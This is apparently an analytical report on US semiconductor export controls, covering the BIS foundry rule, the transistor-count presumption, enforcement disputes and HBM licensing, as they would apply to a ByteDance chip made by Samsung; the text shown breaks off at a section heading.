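BIS wrote the foundry rule after TSMC dies were found in AI processors from Huawei, a Chinese technology company that US rules barred TSMC from supplying. In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die inside. TSMC says it stopped all shipments to Huawei in September 2020, according to Taiwan News. TSMC had made the die for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and suspended shipments to Sophgo after the discovery.

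The US House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote to BIS that Sophgo had ordered the dies as if they were for its own products and then diverted them to Huawei. Citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, the committee valued the wafers at roughly $500 million and said Huawei had obtained millions of dies in 2023 and 2024. Sophgo has denied doing any business with Huawei. TSMC said in its 2024 annual report that it had told US and Taiwanese authorities in October 2024 that a customer's chip might have reached a restricted company.

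TSMC could have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the US investigation, according to two people cited by The Japan Times (2025). US rules allow a penalty of up to twice the value of the unauthorized sales, so $500 million in such sales would allow a $1 billion penalty (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*). The final amount could be much lower. In 2023, the disk-drive maker Seagate paid $300 million over its sale of $1.1 billion worth of drives to Huawei. In August 2026, the committee still described TSMC's penalty as a possibility.

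Bloomberg Law's *TSMC Warns of Limits of Ability to Keep Its AI Chips* (2025) quotes TSMC as saying that its place in the supply chain "inherently limits its visibility" into who uses its chips. A foundry that ships bare dies does not see the finished product, though a company under investigation also has an obvious interest in making this point.

### The presumption

Before 2025, a foundry could usually accept a designer's statement about a chip's performance unless it noticed a warning sign. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published one such sign in October 2023: a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was likely to need a license. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the 3A090 thresholds. Foundries had no guidance for checking a customer's claims about those chips.

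Under the January 2025 rule, a foundry or packaging company that wants to export an advanced logic chip must now presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a, the most powerful class, and is meant for data centers. A logic chip counts as advanced if it is made with a 16/14-nanometer or newer process, or if it has non-planar transistors. Companies had to comply from January 31, 2025.

This definition covers far more than AI processors. A phone processor made on a 4-nanometer line is initially presumed restricted, as SeedChip is. But the presumption applies only to foundries and packaging companies, so a distributor that resells the finished chip can classify it by its actual performance.

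BIS chose manufacturing process and transistor count as its tests because the companies handling the chip can check them. A foundry knows which process it used and can work out the transistor count with the packager. Neither check requires the foundry to judge performance from the customer's design file.

If a foundry cannot overcome the presumption, it must treat the chip as a 3A090.a product, however slow it is. BIS expected this to happen fairly rarely and estimated that the rule would add 375 license applications a year. Most of the foundries' revenue comes from designers in the United States, Taiwan and allied countries, and the rule lets those designers vouch for their own chips.

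On the day it released the rule, BIS also added Sophgo and 15 other companies to the Entity List. In *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025), BIS accused them of acting "at the behest of Beijing" to advance China's chip industry.

### Three ways to overcome it

If BIS has approved the chip's designer, the foundry can rely on the designer's datasheet or other statement of the chip's total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. BIS named 33 approved designers in January 2025, including Nvidia, Apple, Broadcom and Qualcomm.

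A company not on the approved list could still count as an authorized designer if it was headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of mostly allied countries. It could not be located in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China, or have an ultimate parent based there. It also had to give the foundry information for a quarterly report to BIS, which includes a questionnaire on, for example, whether the designer lacks a website and whether any company in its corporate family is based in a D:5 country. Since April 13, 2026, a designer has also had to apply for a place on the approved list, and its authorized status ends 180 days after it submits the application.

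A foundry can package the chip itself at a site outside Macau and the D:5 countries, then attest that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. BIS reasoned that a foundry that packages the chip knows what went into the product and does not have to rely on the customer's claims.

**Packaging by an approved company.** A packaging company on a second BIS list can make the same attestation. The list had 24 companies in January 2025, including Amkor, ASE, TSMC and Samsung Electronics.

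Both packaging routes use what the rule calls the "aggregated approximated transistor count." To calculate it, a company estimates the number of transistors on each advanced logic die in the package and adds the results. Splitting a large processor into several small dies therefore does not lower the count. The count excludes memory dies because they are not logic.

A company can estimate a die's transistor count by multiplying its area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimeter. No real design fills the whole die that tightly, so this usually overstates the total, and a result below the limit is safe. For close cases, the company can count the transistors in the layout file with standard design software.

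The January 2025 rule also set higher limits for later years, but only for packages without HBM:

| Year in which the export is completed | Limit with HBM | Limit without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | 30 billion as written |
| 2029 or later | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The dip in 2028 looks like a drafting mistake. The text grants the 35 billion limit to exports completed "in 2027" and does not mention 2028, but BIS probably meant the limit to stay in place until 2029. Another paragraph is plainly wrong because, read literally, it would have foundries presume that chips *below* the limits are restricted. BIS's explanation at the front of the rule states the presumption correctly.

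### Why the transistor count is not enough

A low transistor count removes the presumption, but Samsung still needs a license to deliver the chip to ByteDance if the chip's real performance puts it in 3A090.a. The presumption also covers only 3A090.a, so a chip that passes the transistor test can still fall in the lower class, 3A090.b, which is controlled for China too.

BIS considers it "very unlikely" that a chip below the limit is an advanced AI chip, but the first processor from the American startup Groq is an exception. It has about 26.8 billion transistors and is made on a 14-nanometer process. By Groq's published figures, it performs up to 750 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. That gives it a TPP of 6,000, well above the 4,800 at which any data-center chip falls under 3A090.a.

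So to ship SeedChip without a license, Samsung would have needed a transistor count below 30 billion and performance figures outside both classes. The rule did not say that the foundry had to measure performance itself. According to BIS, the packaging conditions make a customer's own statement about performance more credible. This suggests that Samsung could have given weight to ByteDance's figures once it had confirmed the count, though it would have run the risk that they were false.

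### Where ByteDance and Samsung stood

ByteDance could not vouch for SeedChip because its Beijing headquarters kept it from being an authorized designer. BIS also does not consider companies with a parent in a D:5 country for the approved list. BIS says such companies could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information. ByteDance's Singapore unit was also ineligible.

Samsung was in a much better position. As the foundry, it could package SeedChip at one of its own sites outside China and attest to the count. It was also on the list of approved packaging companies. ByteDance could have hired another listed company instead, but Samsung would then have needed that company's attestation before sending it the dies.

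Under either arrangement, Samsung could not send ByteDance bare dies, because a company BIS trusted had to package them first. Sophgo's order would have faced the same requirement, since a Chinese designer could no longer get unpackaged dies from TSMC based only on its own description of them.

### The fastest SeedChip Samsung could have shipped

The limit of 30 billion transistors implies a maximum die area, which in turn implies a limit on performance. WikiChip Fuse's *Samsung 5 nm and 4 nm Update* estimates that Samsung's 5-nanometer process fits close to 130 million transistors per square millimeter and its 4-nanometer process 137 million. A common estimate for the older 14-nanometer process is about 33 million. These are outside estimates for the densest type of circuit, and Samsung's own numbers may differ somewhat.

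At 5 nanometers, with 130 million transistors per square millimeter, 30 billion transistors take up about 231 square millimeters. If a die of that size had a TPP of 1,600, its performance density would be 1,600 ÷ 231, or 6.9. That is above the 3A090.a density threshold of 5.92, so SeedChip would have to stay below a TPP of 1,600. The 4-nanometer die is slightly smaller and has the same limit.

The result is different for the 14-nanometer process, where 30 billion transistors would cover about 909 square millimeters, more than the maximum of about 858 for a single die. A chip of 858 square millimeters with a TPP just below 2,400 would have a performance density of 2.8, which is outside both classes. At a TPP of 2,400, it would fall under 3A090.b.

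| Samsung process | Area for 30 billion transistors (mm²) | TPP must stay below | Compared with the H20's TPP of 2,368 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 nm | 909 | 2,400 | 101% |
| 5 nm | 231 | 1,600 | 68% |
| 4 nm | 219 | 1,600 | 68% |

The oldest process has the highest limit because its transistors are larger, so the same number of them covers more silicon and the performance density falls. Groq's chip suggests that 14-nanometer circuits can reach a TPP of 2,400 fairly easily. But to use the full allowance, ByteDance would need a die of at least 750 square millimeters, more than three times the area of the 5-nanometer version. Older transistors also use more electricity for each operation, which is a serious drawback in a chip that will run around the clock.

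Nobody has reported which process SeedChip uses. In 2024 ByteDance planned a 5-nanometer chip with Broadcom, and it would be unlikely to go back to 14 nanometers for a new 2026 processor. The limit of 1,600 is therefore more likely to apply, and it would also apply at 2 nanometers.

Counting transistors from the layout file would help a little. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimeters, or about 98 million per square millimeter. If SeedChip were equally dense, 30 billion transistors would cover 305 square millimeters, still far short of the 500 square millimeters at which the limit starts to rise above 1,600. To reach 2,400, ByteDance would have to spread its transistors over a 750-square-millimeter die and leave more than two-thirds of a 5-nanometer die's capacity unused. The rule's wording seems to allow this, but it would be expensive, and BIS might well have treated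 it as evasion.

The foundry rule also excluded the largest designs that the 3A090 thresholds permit, those with more than 1,500 square millimeters of logic spread over several dies. Even at 14 nanometers, that area can hold almost 50 billion transistors. Such a package would pass only if a count from the layout file were far below that figure.

License Exception NAC, the notification procedure for data-center chips in 3A090.b, could have raised the limit for a 14-nanometer chip. An 858-square-millimeter die stays in that class up to a TPP of just under 4,800, about twice the H20's. A 231-square-millimeter die cannot use the exception, because it enters 3A090.a at a TPP of 1,600 without passing through 3A090.b. A deal under the exception would also depend on BIS not objecting, which is not a secure basis for a product that takes years to develop.

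### How it compares with the H20

The H20 uses the same die as the H100, so it also has 80 billion transistors. Because Nvidia is an approved designer, its statement that the H20 falls outside 3A090.a is enough for TSMC to overcome the presumption. If ByteDance had designed an identical chip, Samsung would have needed a license to deliver it, because the transistor count would have been far too high and ByteDance's own statement would not have been enough.

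A 5-nanometer SeedChip just under the limit could perform almost 200 trillion 8-bit operations per second, compared with 296 trillion for the H20. If the two chips had equally fast memory, they would still generate answers from an 8-bit version of Llama 3 70B at the same speed for a single user.

The difference would appear with more users. Arithmetic would become the bottleneck at about 25 simultaneous users on SeedChip, compared with 37 on the H20. SeedChip would also take 2.8 seconds to process a 4,000-token prompt, compared with 1.9 seconds on the H20.

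Three such SeedChips would roughly match two H20s in arithmetic performance. The 100,000 units planned for 2026 would then equal at most about 68,000 H20s, roughly a third of what ByteDance reportedly bought in 2024. A run of 350,000 units would equal about 236,000. A SeedChip that needed no license could have covered a useful part of the company's needs, but it could not have replaced Nvidia at the reported volumes.

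The higher transistor limits for later years would not have changed this. At 5 nanometers, 40 billion transistors cover about 308 square millimeters, and the TPP would still have to stay below 1,600. ByteDance could have used the extra 10 billion transistors for memory built into the processor, but at the usual six transistors per bit, that memory would have held only about 200 megabytes. Llama's weights occupy 70 gigabytes.

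### What the chip industry objected to

Chip companies did not dispute the rule's purpose, but they thought it covered too many chips. SIA, the main US industry group, asked BIS in its *Comments of the Semiconductor Industry Association On The Interim Final Rule* (2025) to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors. It argued that such chips were unlikely to be used for AI training, which it took to be the government's main concern.

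Under a blanket exemption, a company could have joined eight dies, each with just under 10 billion transistors, in one package with almost as many transistors as an H100. BIS had warned about this kind of repackaging. SIA seems to have anticipated the problem, because it offered a narrower exemption that would exclude chips with HBM or with connections for linking dies.

SIA's request about prototypes is directly relevant to SeedChip. Designers often test a new chip on a multi-project wafer, which carries several customers' designs to share the cost. The foundry typically delivers a few hundred dies per design, often unpackaged. SIA wanted BIS to exempt these wafers or to accept the foundry's word that each die had fewer than 30 billion transistors. If BIS would do neither, SIA proposed allowing each customer 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per production run.

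If ByteDance's first SeedChip samples were coming from Samsung, the presumption applied to them as it would to a full production order. To ship them to ByteDance without a license, Samsung would first have had to package them or have an approved company do so.

SIA also pointed out a timing problem. A foundry must have an outside packaging company's attestation about the finished chip before it sends that company the wafers, so the company can only attest to a plan. This objection seems fair, although a plan for the package would normally show how many dies go into it. Samsung could have avoided this problem by packaging SeedChip itself.

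Another objection was that the rule does not specify whether "dummy" transistors count toward the 30 billion. These transistors do no computing, but designers add them so that etching and polishing work evenly across the wafer. Whether they count would not matter to a company using the area method, which does not depend on what is on the die. It could matter a great deal if ByteDance had designed SeedChip close to the limit and Samsung was counting from the layout file.

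BIS does not appear to have published a reply to these requests.

### Whether Chinese designers used the packaging routes

Some evidence suggests that the packaging routes worked for Chinese companies. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report, said that TSMC had been able to check the computing power and other features of certain Chinese designs to determine whether US controls covered them. One source with direct knowledge said that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometer process until November 19, 2026. Reuters could not verify the arrangements behind those orders, so some may have been licensed or relied on something other than a transistor count.

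Samsung evidently had its own Chinese customers. The same article cites a Financial Times report that both foundries suspended some shipments to China after the November 2026 rule, which closed the packaging routes to designers like ByteDance.

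## The dispute over enforcement and the November 2026 rule

Before the November 2026 rule closed the packaging routes, people in Washington disagreed about whether foundries still had to follow the foundry rule. The dispute began in May 2025, when BIS announced that it would not enforce a different regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. The answer mattered a great deal for an unknown chip designer in Malaysia but much less for ByteDance, because the license requirements for Chinese companies predate both the foundry rule and the AI Diffusion Rule.

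### Why the foundry rule depended on the Diffusion Rule

The foundry rule classifies an advanced logic chip under 3A090.a until the foundry shows otherwise. That classification can stop a shipment only if another part of the EAR requires a license for that class of chip, given its destination and recipient.

Before 2025, 3A090.a chips needed a license only for certain destinations, including China, and for customers covered by the headquarters test. The Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on January 15, 2025, introduced a worldwide license requirement for these chips (Cleary Trade Watch, *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China*, 2025). BIS published the foundry rule the next day and relied on the new requirement to give the presumption effect.

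If a small designer in Malaysia with no known Chinese owner orders a 5-nanometer processor from Samsung, the foundry rule requires Samsung to presume that the chip is a 3A090.a product. If 3A090.a chips need a license everywhere, Samsung must overcome the presumption or apply to BIS for a license, so it has a strong reason to find out who the designer is and what the chip contains. Without the worldwide requirement, Samsung could accept the presumption, label the chip 3A090.a and ship it without a license, because in 2025 neither exporting to Malaysia nor selling to this customer would have required one.

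On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. It said it would issue a replacement "in the future" and tell its enforcement officials to ignore the rule in the meantime, according to *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS did not formally rescind the rule for another 18 months, so the worldwide requirement remained in the EAR even though BIS had promised not to enforce it.

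Chris McGuire and Saif Khan, former US officials who worked on chip policy, argued that this left foundries with no duty to carry out the due diligence. For customers like the Malaysian designer, their reading of the text seems sound.

It is much weaker as an account of what BIS intended. BIS never said it would stop enforcing the foundry rule, which had its own compliance date of January 31, 2025. In the same May announcement, BIS warned companies that using certain Huawei Ascend chips risked violating US export controls. BIS had written the foundry rule because TSMC dies turned up in Ascend processors, so it is unlikely to have meant to drop the rule in that announcement.

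BIS also continued to amend the foundry rule. The original text would have required designers to apply for the approved list by April 13, 2026, to keep vouching for their own chips. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to December 31, effective April 7, so the earlier deadline never applied. BIS expected the extra time to result in 20 more approved designers. The extension suggests that BIS still considered the rule to be in force. However, the amendment did not supply the missing license requirement, for which BIS still cited the provision that the Diffusion Rule had rewritten.

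### The guidance of May 31, 2026

The dispute reported in 2026 was about Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes an anonymous memo, "The floodgates have quietly opened," that began circulating in Washington on May 29. Its author alleged that the administration's enforcement decisions had left Chinese companies free to obtain the most advanced AI chips.

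BIS responded two days later, on a Sunday, with *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). BIS had introduced the headquarters test in November 2023, in section 744.23 of the EAR. In January 2025, the Diffusion Rule moved the test for the most powerful chips into section 742.6, where it became part of the worldwide requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters asked whether the 2023 test still applied.

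BIS said it had not, because the test predated the Diffusion Rule and BIS had only given up enforcing what that rule added.

This reading is more sensible, partly because the alternative has an odd result. The Diffusion Rule moved only the test for the ".a" chips and left the test for the weaker 3A090.b chips where it was. If the moved test had lapsed, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore would have needed a license for a 3A090.b processor but not for a more powerful one.

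The administration was less united than the guidance suggested. Tech Times, relaying a Bloomberg report, said officials spent the following week arguing over whether their policy had left a loophole and whether companies had used it to ship Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese-linked firms in Malaysia and Singapore. It put the possible gap at nearly 18 months, but only about 12 and a half months had passed since BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

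One passage in the guidance suggests BIS thought some chips might already have reached such firms. In it, BIS told bona fide data center operators that, "until further notice," the guidance did not require them to stop using or servicing their equipment. BIS would have had less need to reassure them if every exporter had interpreted the law as BIS did.

Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, said a decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had compounded the confusion. The firm thought the decision's practical effect would be limited because the GAO cannot make BIS enforce a rule.

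On June 17, BIS answered a single follow-up question from an exporter in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026). BIS said the guidance covered both the chips and computers in the ".a" paragraphs and ".z" items, which are products that BIS classifies under other entries, for example because of their encryption. ByteDance therefore could not avoid the requirement by having someone mount a 3A090.a SeedChip on a board or in a server first.

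Neither document mentions foundries, packaging companies or the presumption. The guidance strengthened McGuire and Khan's case for designers with no Chinese parent, because BIS confirmed that its non-enforcement policy still applied to the worldwide requirement when the chips were not for companies based in D:5 countries or Macau. A foundry could read that as permission to ship an unverified die to the Malaysian designer.

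### Moolenaar's letter

Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, raised this problem on August 6, 2026, when he wrote to Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS. Moolenaar warned that foundries might assume the non-enforcement of the Diffusion Rule also applied to the foundry rule. They could then export unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without checking them.

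Moolenaar did not claim that this had happened. To the committee's knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule since it took effect, and many companies already seemed to read the law strictly. This is useful evidence of how the industry behaved, though the committee had limited means of checking. In the same letter, Moolenaar asked BIS to brief his staff by August 31 on whether it had found any diversion caused by foundries ignoring the rule.

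Foundries had good reasons to be cautious. TSMC faced a possible $1 billion penalty over the Sophgo dies, and the worldwide requirement was still in the regulations. A foundry that relied on the May 2025 announcement would have been trusting BIS not to change its position.

Moolenaar suggested two remedies. BIS could issue guidance like that of May 31, confirming that the worldwide requirement still applied to exports from foundries. Or it could formally rescind the Diffusion Rule and write a separate worldwide requirement for foundries and packaging companies.

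His warning about Sophgo only partly fits the supposed gap. The letter describes Sophgo as a Chinese design firm, and orders from a company known to be Chinese would have needed a license on any reasonable reading. The greater danger was a front company in a third country that hid its Chinese owner. A foundry that had stopped checking its customers would be less likely to discover that owner.

### Whether the gap ever covered ByteDance

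SeedChip would have escaped control only if either the presumption or the license requirement had lapsed for a designer headquartered in China. The presumption came from the foundry rule, which BIS never stopped enforcing. The license requirement depended on where Samsung delivered the chips. The chip counts as 3A090.a in the table, on the assumption that Samsung has not overcome the presumption.

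| Designer's headquarters | Place of delivery | Origin of the license requirement | In doubt after May 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | China | October 2022 controls | No |
| China | Singapore or South Korea | Headquarters test of November 2023 | Some exporters asked; BIS confirmed it on May 31, 2026 |
| Malaysia | Malaysia | AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 | Yes, until November 19, 2026 |

The need for a license was clearest for deliveries to China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security revised how it reviews license applications for certain chips going there, which would have been pointless if exporters no longer needed licenses.

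For about a year, it was less clear whether delivery to ByteDance's Singapore unit required a license, because that depended on the test that the Diffusion Rule had moved. BIS had not yet issued its guidance when Reuters reported the Samsung talks in February 2026, so a lawyer could have argued that a 3A090.a SeedChip could go to Singapore without a license. Acting on that argument would have been a serious risk for Samsung, since BIS later maintained that the license requirement had applied all along.

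ByteDance's situation differed from that of the Malaysian designer, the case where McGuire and Khan's argument was strongest. ByteDance is too well known to pass for a company without a Chinese parent, and it was reportedly negotiating with Samsung under its own name.

Nothing in the May 2025 announcement supports reading it as ending the presumption for Chinese designers as well. If it had, ByteDance could have gained a noticeably faster chip, because Samsung could have gone back to relying on ByteDance's own performance figures. A large single-die SeedChip could then have had a TPP of almost 2,400, whereas a 5-nanometer version had to stay below 1,600 with the presumption in place.

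### What the November rule changed for foundries

BIS announced the rule on Sunday, November 15, 2026, and it took effect that Thursday. In its press release, BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, which is an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation. Most of the rule concerns Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centers, but BIS also used it to settle the dispute about foundries.

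The Bureau of Industry and Security rescinded the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide license requirement. Morrison Foerster explains that the bureau restored the earlier requirements for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, then added the five countries with a higher risk of diversion. Samsung now needs a license to send a 3A090.a chip to the Malaysian designer because Malaysia is one of those five.

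BIS then limited how foundries can overcome the presumption for designers connected to those countries. A foundry can no longer clear their chips by packaging them and counting the transistors itself, or by having an approved packaging company do so, and can rely only on the designer's status. The restriction applies if the designer is located in a listed country or has its ultimate parent in one. ByteDance's Singapore unit meets both conditions.

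BIS said it made the rule to give the US government "critical oversight" of companies from certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. Under the packaging routes, Samsung could ship a qualifying chip without asking BIS. Now BIS must first approve either the designer or the sale.

This makes SeedChip's actual performance almost irrelevant to whether Samsung needs a license. In February 2026, Samsung could have taken a modest 14-nanometer chip with 5 billion transistors and a TPP of 400, packaged it in South Korea, attested to its transistor count and shipped it to Beijing. Since November 19, Samsung has had to treat the same chip as a 3A090.a product. Samsung also can't use License Exception NAC, because it covers 3A090.b chips and Samsung can no longer show that SeedChip is one.

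A chip made on an older process with flat transistors, such as 28 nanometers, would still be outside the presumption. But ByteDance would gain little from it, because the chip would use far more electricity for the same work.

Chinese designers of phone processors and other advanced chips unrelated to AI can also no longer use the transistor count to avoid the restrictions. BIS has accepted this effect so that it no longer has to depend on private companies' checks.

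Moolenaar praised the rule in the House Select Committee on China's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) but did not mention foundries. BIS had done half of what he proposed in his second remedy. Neither BIS's summary of the rule nor Morrison Foerster's overview mentions a separate worldwide requirement for foundries, so a front company in a country outside the list may still be a weak point. The headquarters test would apply to that company only if the foundry knew, or had reason to know, who owned it.

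### Orders in progress and public comments

BIS gave foundries very little time to adjust. Morrison Foerster describes a conditional 30-day savings clause for shipments already en route. Such a clause normally lets goods that left before a rule took effect arrive under the old terms, in this case until about December 19. Wafers still in Samsung's factory on November 19 were not en route, and because about 16 weeks pass between logic die and shipment, much of any order in progress would have been too early in production to qualify.

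Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies have a longer period, 90 days, to obtain licenses. This period does not extend a foundry's right to ship. Samsung and TSMC have reportedly suspended some shipments to China, which fits this reading.

If Samsung delivered any SeedChips before November 19 under the packaging routes, ByteDance could probably keep using them. Because ByteDance is neither a foundry nor a packaging company, it could also move the chips between its own sites according to their actual performance. But Samsung would have needed a license to ship any remaining units planned for 2026.

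The regulation is an "interim final rule," which means it took effect before BIS asked for comments. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, and BIS may then revise the rule. Samsung would be unwise to count on a revision, because BIS issued the 2025 foundry rule the same way and apparently did not answer the chip industry's objections.

### The reaction in South Korea

*美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (Lee, 2026), published in the Korean technology newspaper ETNews two days before the rule took effect, reported that the United States had closed a "fast track" and that the change could hurt Korean packaging companies and foundries such as Samsung. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean: Samsung Electronics, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco.

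These companies remain on BIS's list, but their transistor counts no longer help designers from the affected countries. According to Lee, small and midsized designers without approved status were the main users of the packaging routes. Each Korean company's loss will depend on how many of those customers came from China, Southeast Asia or another listed place. Samsung could lose both the fabrication and the packaging of a chip like SeedChip.

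The Korean companies can still attest for unapproved designers elsewhere. That work could grow after December 31, 2026, when designers in allied countries will have to apply for approval to keep vouching for their own chips. Any that miss the deadline could turn to the packaging routes.

Lee said the target was Chinese-funded shell companies in Southeast Asia that split up a design to keep its transistor count below the limit, then had it made in South Korea or Taiwan. Splitting a design across several dies in one package would not have worked, because the limit applied to their combined transistor count. But a company could have ordered many small chips in separate packages and connected them in a server. SeedChip would have been similar if ByteDance had kept each chip under 30 billion transistors and installed 100,000 of them, though ByteDance would not have needed a shell company.

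Lee also presented the rule as fallout from the "Jensen Huang affair," the controversy that month over Nvidia's chief executive. The controversy may have affected the timing, but BIS had already promised a replacement for the Diffusion Rule in May 2025. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, calls the rule "long-awaited."

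### SeedChip's position at three dates

The following table assumes that ByteDance designs the chip, Samsung makes it on a 14-nanometer or newer process, and BIS has not granted a license.

| | February 11, 2026 | May 31, 2026 | November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | In the EAR, but BIS was not enforcing it | Unchanged | Rescinded |
| Presumption that SeedChip is a 3A090.a chip | Applied | Applied | Applies |
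| Can a transistor count overcome the presumption? | Yes, if below 30 billion and if Samsung (outside China) or an approved company packaged the chip | Yes, on the same terms | No |
| Fastest 5-nanometer SeedChip that Samsung could ship without a license | TPP just under 1,600 | TPP just under 1,600 | None |
| License to deliver a 3A090.a SeedChip to China | Required | Required | Required |
| License to deliver a 3A090.a SeedChip to ByteDance in Singapore | Required in BIS's view, though the text left room for argument | Required, as BIS confirmed that day | Required because of both the customer's headquarters and the destination |

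## Memory: what Samsung may sell to ByteDance

Since November 19, 2026, Samsung has needed a license to make almost any useful SeedChip for ByteDance, but it can still sell the company most kinds of memory without one. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the exception, and the rules for it depend on whether it ships alone or in a package with a processor. Reuters wrote only of "memory chip supplies," so the talks could have concerned any of three kinds of sale:

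| What Samsung sells to ByteDance | February 2026 | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Loose HBM stacks, delivered in China or elsewhere | License required, with a presumption of denial | The same |
| HBM packaged with SeedChip in South Korea | No license if the processor was outside 3A090 and Samsung overcame the foundry presumption | License required, because SeedChip counts as a 3A090.a chip |
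| Ordinary memory (DDR, LPDDR, GDDR) and flash | Normally no license | The same |

DRAM is the working memory that holds data while a processor uses it. DDR, LPDDR, GDDR and HBM are all types of DRAM. DDR is the standard memory in servers, LPDDR is a low-power version developed for phones, and GDDR is a faster version developed for graphics cards. Flash is slower than DRAM but keeps its contents when the power is off.

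### How BIS defines HBM

BIS created entry 3A090.c in December 2024 because Chinese AI chips depended on imported HBM. A processor and its HBM usually come from different production lines and meet only at the packaging stage, so Washington could withhold the memory even when a Chinese factory made the processor. BIS (2024) defined the entry by how much data the memory can move for its size:

**Memory bandwidth density = bandwidth (gigabytes per second) ÷ area of the stack or package (square millimeters)**

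Memory with a bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per square millimeter falls under 3A090.c, whether or not it follows the industry's official HBM standard. Designers could have easily avoided a limit on bandwidth alone by surrounding a processor with more stacks that were smaller and slower, at little extra cost. According to BIS, every HBM stack in production when the rule was issued exceeded the threshold.

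Manufacturers' specifications support that. A standard stack of HBM2, which reached the market in 2016, delivers 256 gigabytes per second. SK Hynix, Samsung's South Korean rival, gave the stack's dimensions as 7.75 by 11.87 millimeters, or 92 square millimeters. Its density is therefore 256 ÷ 92, or about 2.8. HBM3E, introduced in 2023, delivers up to 1,254 gigabytes per second from a stack of about 121 square millimeters, for a density of about 10.4.

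| Memory | Bandwidth of one stack or chip (GB/s) | Approximate area (mm²) | Density | Under 3A090.c? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3E | 1,254 | 121 | 10.4 | Yes |
| HBM2 | 256 | 92 | 2.8 | Yes |
| GDDR7 | 128 | 168 | 0.8 | No |
| LPDDR5X | 68 | 175 | 0.4 | No |

The areas vary slightly between manufacturers, but not enough to change any of these classifications. An HBM3E stack would have to cover 627 square millimeters, five times its actual area, to reach the threshold.

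If a stack is inside a package, the definition tells the exporter to divide bandwidth by the area of the package. Read literally, this means Samsung could take an HBM3E stack out of the entry by sealing it in a package the size of a large processor. The buyer would have to remove the stack from the package to use it next to a processor, and BIS would probably treat the sale as evasion.

### Why the control covers Korean-made stacks

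Covington, a law firm, notes that the advanced computing foreign direct product rule applies to everything in 3A090, so it has covered HBM since BIS added the new paragraph. One qualifying American tool on Samsung's memory line is enough to bring an HBM stack under US jurisdiction.

Samsung then needs a license to send the stack to China, or anywhere else for a company headquartered in China, so ByteDance's Singapore unit cannot receive loose HBM without a license either. BIS reviews applications under a presumption of approval if neither the recipient nor its ultimate parent is based in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. ByteDance would face a presumption of denial. HBM is also ineligible for License Exception NAC, the notification procedure for 3A090.b chips, because BIS worried that buyers would divert it into more powerful products.

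The November 2026 rule seems to have left this control unchanged. Morrison Foerster notes that the new restriction on data centers serving Chinese companies excludes HBM, and the Bureau of Industry and Security does not mention HBM in its summary of the rule.

### The narrow license exception

BIS made one exception for loose HBM. Its *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* lets a company from the United States or a close partner country, including South Korea, ship stacks with a density below 3.3 to a packaging site without a license, even if the site is in China.

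The chip's designer has to buy the HBM directly from the seller, and the seller has to ship it straight to the packaging site. Distributors can't take part. The finished chip has to stay below the 3A090 thresholds, and it can't be packaged at a Chinese facility that also produces advanced chips.

The remaining steps depend on who owns the packaging site. An American or allied owner must confirm in writing that it packaged the memory and sent the product to the named designer. Any other site must send the finished chips back to the seller, which counts the stacks inside. If more than 1% are missing, the seller must resolve the discrepancy before shipping anything further. If it cannot, it must report the discrepancy to BIS within 60 days.

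These conditions don't exclude Chinese designers as such, so ByteDance could in principle buy HBM this way, but the density limit makes the right nearly worthless. Standard HBM2 qualifies at 2.8, but a faster version that delivers 307 gigabytes per second is just over the limit at 3.34. HBM3E is far above it. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* noted that BIS's 3.3 was hard to interpret without knowing which stack areas the agency had used, but HBM3E wouldn't qualify with any plausible area.

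Four stacks of HBM2 together deliver 1,024 gigabytes per second. A graphics card with GDDR7, which Samsung can sell without using the exception, reaches 1,792 gigabytes per second. By early 2026 the Chinese memory maker CXMT was also producing second-generation HBM, according to *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026), an analysis by two researchers associated with the think tank IAPS.

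### HBM packaged with the processor

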